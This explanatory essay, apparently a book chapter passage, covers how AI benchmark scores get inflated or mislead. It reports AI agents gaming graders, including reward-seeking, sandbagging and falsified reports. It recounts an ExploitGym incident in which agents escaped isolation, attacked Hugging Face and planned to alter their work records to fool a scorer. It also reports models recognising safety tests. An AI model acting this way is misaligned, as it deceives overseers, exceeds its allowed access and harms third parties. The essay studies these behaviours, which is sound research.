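probability of danger × share of the danger removed > C / L

A family that shelters from a tornado removes most of the danger to itself, but a citizen who writes to a politician about nuclear weapons barely reduces the danger of war. Someone who believes the Bulletin's statement but is thinking only of their own safety could therefore reasonably do nothing. The leaders of nuclear states can reduce the danger far more, but no government has a plan tied to the Doomsday Clock, whereas the institutions that used the terror alert had plans tied to each colour.

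## Audits of AI benchmark scores

AI developers announce new models with tables of benchmark results and advertise first-place rankings, so a few extra points can be worth a lot of money. Benchmarks are therefore under far more optimisation pressure than most public risk indices, such as the Doomsday Clock, which hardly anyone has to act on.

### From test questions to a published score

A benchmark has a list of problems and a rule for marking the answers. A tester connects the model to a *harness*, the software that presents each problem and controls what the model may look up or remember. A program, a person or another AI model marks the answers, and the score is usually the share marked correct. The developer then decides which scores to publish.

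Developers can raise the result at each stage without making the model more capable. Test questions can get into the training data, either deliberately or because both came from the same public websites. This is called *contamination*. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and can solve a share a of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised a fifth of the test will score 68%. Developers can also enter many versions of a model and keep the best result, tune a version to the test's format, or publish only the flattering numbers. (A model that learns to pursue the score for itself is a separate problem.)

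The harness alone can change a score greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize, which runs the test, considers both results legitimate. The first harness compares all models on equal terms, and the second measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%, which is accurate but would be unfair to compare with a rival's score from the first harness.

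Differences between reported scores can be hard to trace. OpenAI's results for earlier models on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, did not match those of Epoch AI, the research group that runs it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the cause could be a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290).

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

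Auditors can detect contamination by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of primary school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing the original questions. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain the general progress.

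A more recent audit examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs from public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug description never mentioned.

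That makes about 82 faulty problems. If a model could pass these only by luck or memorisation, the highest score it could reach without either would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

Memory seems to have helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full test. Its written reasoning on one of them included a reference to the software release that introduced a required but undocumented option. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the human programmer's fix or details of the task word for word.

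The two faults push the score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. At lower scores, a better programmer passes more tests. Near the maximum score, most of the remaining problems are ones that a good programmer would fail but a model that remembers the answer would pass. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, in which a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down beyond it. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score.

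The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to each model's score. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss those that were too lenient, which models pass.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by matching the difficulty of their new questions to that of the old ones.

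### Twenty-seven private entries

It is harder to leak a test whose questions keep changing. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023, anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale where

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its contests with the other.

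*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Arena with data on two million contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had entered several unreleased versions of a model under aliases and could then publish only the best score. Meta had 27 such entries in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten.

How much a company gains from this depends on why the versions' scores differ. If the versions are equally good, the winner was lucky, and its score will fall as new votes come in. This is the regressional effect, which also occurs when an employer hires whoever interviewed best out of 200. If voters do prefer one version, the company has used the Arena to find it, and the high score should last.

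To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap on the leaderboard that could fit four models from other companies or laboratories. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that may discard its unlucky entries benefits from this noise.

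The main dispute is over how much a score rises when the best of many entries is kept. The margins of error in the experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, in which case the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 entries and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as votes accumulate. The two figures are compatible if the entries in the experiment had received only about a thousand votes each. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger gain, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

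LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about access. LMArena published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer may enter as many as the site can handle. It had tested nine for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the paper's authors. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories. Perhaps private testing was open to everyone, but only a few companies knew how useful it was.

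A company can also train on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data, then compared their answers with those of a rival model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

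| Arena data in the training mix | Contests won on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena points out that an AI model judged these contests, not human voters. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the human rankings. But a correlation among existing models may not hold once someone trains a model to do well on one of the two measures, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The experiment therefore shows that it is easy to tune a model to ArenaHard, but it remains uncertain how much the model would gain with human voters.

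Meta tuned a model for the Arena. In April 2025 its Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the entry was a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one the public could use.

Some of the Arena's faults involve no gaming. Singh and colleagues report that the site had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, and that voters' questions had meanwhile moved away from English and towards coding and mathematics. A retired model keeps the score it earned on old questions. When the researchers simulated four models and retired one halfway through such a shift, the order of the other three changed too.

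### Tests that never measured much

A benchmark can also be a poor proxy before anyone competes on it. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the papers of six leading conferences, selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts review them.

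| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". More than a quarter of the papers used questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not show that a model can handle large numbers.

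The lack of statistical analysis matters more as competing models' scores get closer. On a test of 500 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% will score between 76.5% and 83.5% about 95% of the time. When a company announces a two-point lead, the difference may be due to luck alone.

The review also has weaknesses. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the papers date from 2024 or earlier. But poor construct validity does more harm once developers compete on a test, because they will then work hard to improve a number that already had little to do with the goal.

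### When a model reaches the top of the scale

Even a valid test, honestly used, becomes saturated once models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath is a clear recent example. Epoch AI created it with more than 60 mathematicians in 2024 because older tests had become too easy for models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had built from weeks of their own research. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every model, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

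The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But the corrections can explain very little of the rise. Of the 43 remaining problems, 41 are private, and Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of those. At least 29 of the private problems needed no correction, so Astra must have solved at least 28 of them. When Tier 4 came out, all models together had solved three problems.

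Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, along with their solutions. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro had solved in 2025 were among those withheld. A model that misses only one of 41 problems can have missed at most one that OpenAI has never seen.

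A program checks only the final answer, so a model might also get it right without doing the mathematics that should lead to it. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The best evidence that the gain is real comes from outside the benchmark. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both problems were unsolved, so the answers could not have leaked. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, and 63% of the results were full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with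 a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. In the same month, 30 expert reviewers marked AI solutions to ten research problems for First Proof (2026). The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for $36 in total, although only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

Announced proofs are also subject to selective reporting. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which makes the success rate impossible to calculate. The rate can be calculated for OpenAI's October release because Leech and colleagues report that about 4,000 problems were tried. It was about 9%, or 6% for full solutions alone.

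Adamczewski and Bloom chose their test questions in advance, selecting 68 open questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per question. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none.

Models did get much better at mathematics between July 2025 and September 2026, and the Tier 4 score was a good guide to that improvement for most of the period, even though developers were competing on it. But Astra is now within one problem of a perfect Tier 4 score while scoring 3% on the Erdős questions, so Tier 4 can no longer measure further progress.

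### Right once and right every time

A high score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts computer-checked work on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, with questions that models still get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and counted how often each succeeded at least once, on a single try, and every time.

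The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try and succeeded at least once in every group. But they were consistently right across repeated tries and variants in an average of only 85.8% of groups. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

A small error rate is enough to cause a gap of this size. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will give four right answers in a row with probability

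0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

and twenty in a row with probability 54%. Somebody who asks a single question will hardly notice the errors, while a company that has automated a twenty-step task will see it fail nearly half of the time. More thinking time was not much help with the hardest part. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved it far less than it improved work with text and symbols.

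These scores probably understate how reliable models are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. They argue that benchmarks usually measure the most a model can do, which hides how often it fails at simple things. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of paying a bonus for only one of two tasks, but the test results aren't evidence that developers neglected reliability because of the benchmarks, since reliability may just be harder to improve.

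### Safety scores that follow ability

Companies also publish safety scores, which can rise without any work on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, a word they use for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They took the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. They used this sum as a measure of general ability, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

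Scores on several benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Some tests of bias and of resistance to misuse showed little or no correlation with ability. On a test of knowledge that could help somebody build weapons, more capable models were rated more dangerous.

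The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark measures the intended property or mostly measures general ability. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy might use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed ability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

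A safety test whose scores rise with a model's ability may still measure something important. A model that gives dangerous medical advice out of ignorance becomes safer when it learns more medicine. The correlation also doesn't prove that ability causes the higher scores, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. But a company that would have made its model more capable anyway can't use such a score as evidence that its safety work achieved anything, and a customer who picks the highest-scoring model is mostly choosing for ability.

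Later work describes the problem in terms from psychological testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) names two conditions for trusting a group of benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and correlations between scores should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). TruthfulQA seems to fail the second condition if it ranks models in much the same order as a mathematics exam. To apply the first condition to safety tests, researchers have to agree on what those tests are for, but Bean and colleagues found that benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often target concepts with contested definitions.

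### One number for many abilities

Buyers who don't want to compare many separate benchmarks can look at a composite score. The best known is the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, averages results from a range of benchmarks. According to noze, in the tables that accompanied OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model came fourth on this index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The launch also included near-perfect scores on three other tests. Depending on which results they read, a reader could have concluded that Astra was the best model available or only one of the better ones.

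Composite indices disagree because their makers choose different tests and weights. Epoch AI's index put Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra owed its lead to mathematics, where it scored 170. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a software firm that chose by overall score would have bought the weaker model for its work. The average concealed this difference, just as the Global Health Security Index concealed how hard it was for Americans to see a doctor.

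Saturation also changes how much each test affects the ranking. If an index averages ten tests and every leading model scores about 98% on six of them, those six add almost the same amount to each model's total. The other four then determine the ranking, although each test still officially counts for a tenth. A developer who wants to rank higher will concentrate on those four. The publisher can replace the six saturated tests with harder ones, but the new scores will not be comparable with the previous year's.

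## AI systems that pursue the score itself

Meta knowingly entered a version of its Maverick model that it had optimised for Chatbot Arena, and the model itself only answered questions. But a model that can write and run programs can also act on the measure. It may look for the script that grades its work, alter a test file, or tailor its output to what the grader is likely to reward. The score may then mislead even the model's own developer.

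### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the reward was the game's own score, which counts targets hit along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, reported that the agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent's average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

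AI researchers call gaming by a trained system *reward hacking*. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. The boat's agent hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. The same may be true of a policy that over-optimises a reward model. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might notice that it could pass a programming test by writing in the expected answers, suspect that the *grader* (the program or model that scores its output) would catch this, and solve the problem properly for that reason alone.

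Anyone who watched the boat could see the fault, but the second model behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so watching it doesn't expose the fault.

### Setting the grader against everyone else

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for a case where the two would act differently. If the prompt simply says that the grader wants one thing and the user another, a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants to see. In one trial, GPT-5.5 did this and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

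Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that presented a claim as true. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code that puts text in single quotation marks. The program works equally well with single or double quotation marks, so a model has no reason to choose single ones except the higher score.

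A model that switched to single marks after this training might be trying to please the grader. It might also have inferred that users like single marks too, and be trying to please them. The documents therefore added that somebody else wanted the opposite. This was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little, an invented European law. A second copy of the model learned the same claims with the preferences swapped. The measure compares the two copies:

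grader gap = rate of single marks when only the grader wants them − rate of single marks when only the other party wants them

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with the other party, and 0 for one that ignores both.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the model it was trained from already did.

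They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for three features of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did, whichever party the documents set against it. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on the short programming tasks but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

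After the experiment with quotation marks, which are harmless, the researchers repeated it with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
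| The grader rewards honesty, the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 70 in the late one. The second row is more worrying for anyone who tests models. A tester whose grader rewarded honesty, and whose model knew it, would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest. When the model held the opposite belief about the grader, the same training made it much less honest. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

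The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore changed little, and nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient to the model, which would have lowered both rates.

The researchers also found that the larger gap in later versions was not explained by their absorbing documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall them. They did find larger gaps in two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained separately on coding tasks with weak checks. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 in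 one model after that training, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the first model at least seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

All the evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the set-up was poor. They had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably.

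### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour, such as guessing what the grader will reward. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test explanations they had so far argued about in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

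Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If these are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate method for every kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which may be too few to learn anything specific. But if working out what the grader rewards helps a little on every task, the model practises that 10,000 times in either case.

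An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the same qualitative result. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant by the end, even if it starts out very rare. On a log-log plot, the variety needed for this is nearly a straight line against the starting probability, so each tenfold fall in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Varied training environments should favour any general skill, including arithmetic and doing tasks properly. Reward-seeking therefore needs a further advantage, such as a grader that is easier to satisfy than the task is to complete. The o3 experiment doesn't test whether variety favours reward-seeking, because it followed a single run and did not compare narrow with varied training.

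If the prediction is right, it undermines developers' usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong proxy, which is to add training tasks on which the proxy and the goal disagree. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward on the new tasks will still earn full reward, so training will not push it to change. The extra variety may even strengthen its reward-seeking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

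In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

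The agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags. They held back from submitting them because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on any check of the agents' work, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

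METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
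| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. These numbers are rough because the transcripts were too long for people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol sorted them, and METR had no time to check the sorting in detail. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

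### Impossible tasks, instructions or reward

One explanation is that the benchmark is to blame. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. This explains why they began looking for another way, but not why they kept going when they could have reported that the task was impossible. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

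The boat in effect followed its instructions too literally, but this explanation fits the agents poorly. Their instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. However, some were following instructions from one another. A quarter of the sampled agents had an assignment, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

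The agents' preoccupation with the scorer looks like reward-seeking. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and in the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about how to hide from people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak.

But some of the behaviour doesn't fit the classic reward-seeker, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes as wanting a high reward on its current task. The paper argues that training could just as plausibly produce other, similar motives with different risks. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. One still had a very large budget and hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that has given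 up on its own score loses little by helping, so a reward-seeker might do the same. It is harder to explain why agents routinely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. Either a trained habit of teamwork or concern for the whole group's success would explain it.

Contact with other agents also mattered. Only a small share of the agents that OpenAI launched used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The board had attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat, so this rate may not apply to all the agents. Still, agents that had the chance to join seldom refused on ethical grounds. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

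An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. In the o3 study, both copies of the model had the same task and instructions and differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so neither a badly designed task nor a literal reading of instructions can explain the difference between 87% and 9%. There was no such comparison at OpenAI in July. A useful one would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without other agents to talk to, and vary what it believed about the scorer. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it emerged suddenly.

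### When a model recognises a test

The ExploitGym agents knew they would be scored but were wrong about how. A safety test, by contrast, is supposed to show how a model behaves in ordinary use, so it can mislead if the model recognises it as a test.

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked models to classify them. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. But models may not make this distinction unless asked.

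Other measurements concern a related kind of awareness, that of a grader. A model in training may expect something to score its work without suspecting that the conversation is a safety test. Højmark and colleagues cite several figures, some from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model aimed its final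 action at the grader without mentioning it, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

To see how recognition affects a safety score, suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the situations it takes for real, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. Then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in use, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises no tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is an accurate 10%. If it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate is 2%, although the model is no safer in use. A developer who sees the rate fall from 10% to 2% can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become safer or better at recognising tests.

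Training can change both how a model behaves and how often it recognises a test. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking on their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The training also carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

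A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have anyway, so a high rate of recognition does not by itself make a score worthless. Recognition also does not always improve the score. The late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on which it thought the grader rewarded, so if it mistook a safety test for an ordinary coding exercise, it might look worse than it would with users. Ability scores can also be too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

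## Tests of ways to keep a measure useful

Many of the people who gamed a measure also recorded it. Chinese cities reported their own air quality, and Chicago teachers had access to their pupils' answer sheets. An obvious remedy is to have someone else record the measure, which makes it harder to change the proxy without changing the outcome it stands for.

### Independent measurement

China automated its air pollution monitors, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported PM10 levels just before and just after the change. There was no reason for the air to get dirtier on that day, so a sudden jump indicates how much officials had been under-reporting. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the estimated jump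 was positive in more than 70% of cities, although only 33 of these estimates were statistically significant. Residents also began to search online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had probably left many of them unprotected.

City governments still ran the stations after automation, and some officials kept manipulating the readings by spraying water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities then started buying other things from the firm that monitored them. The chance that a city had given its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were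 still young enough for promotion.

After these contracts, recorded pollution at the firms' stations fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. Cities also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. Satellites are much less precise than ground stations, and cities chose when to sign, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the jump on the day of automation.

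An experiment in Gujarat, India, had a better result. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their emissions. Central payment was evidently not enough in China, where cities could still reward the monitors in other ways. In AI testing, OpenAI similarly paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, on which it reports results.

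Independent measurement does not help when a proxy is accurate but incomplete. Even if an honest examiner marks a reading test perfectly, the pupils may have practised only for that test.

### Hiding what will count

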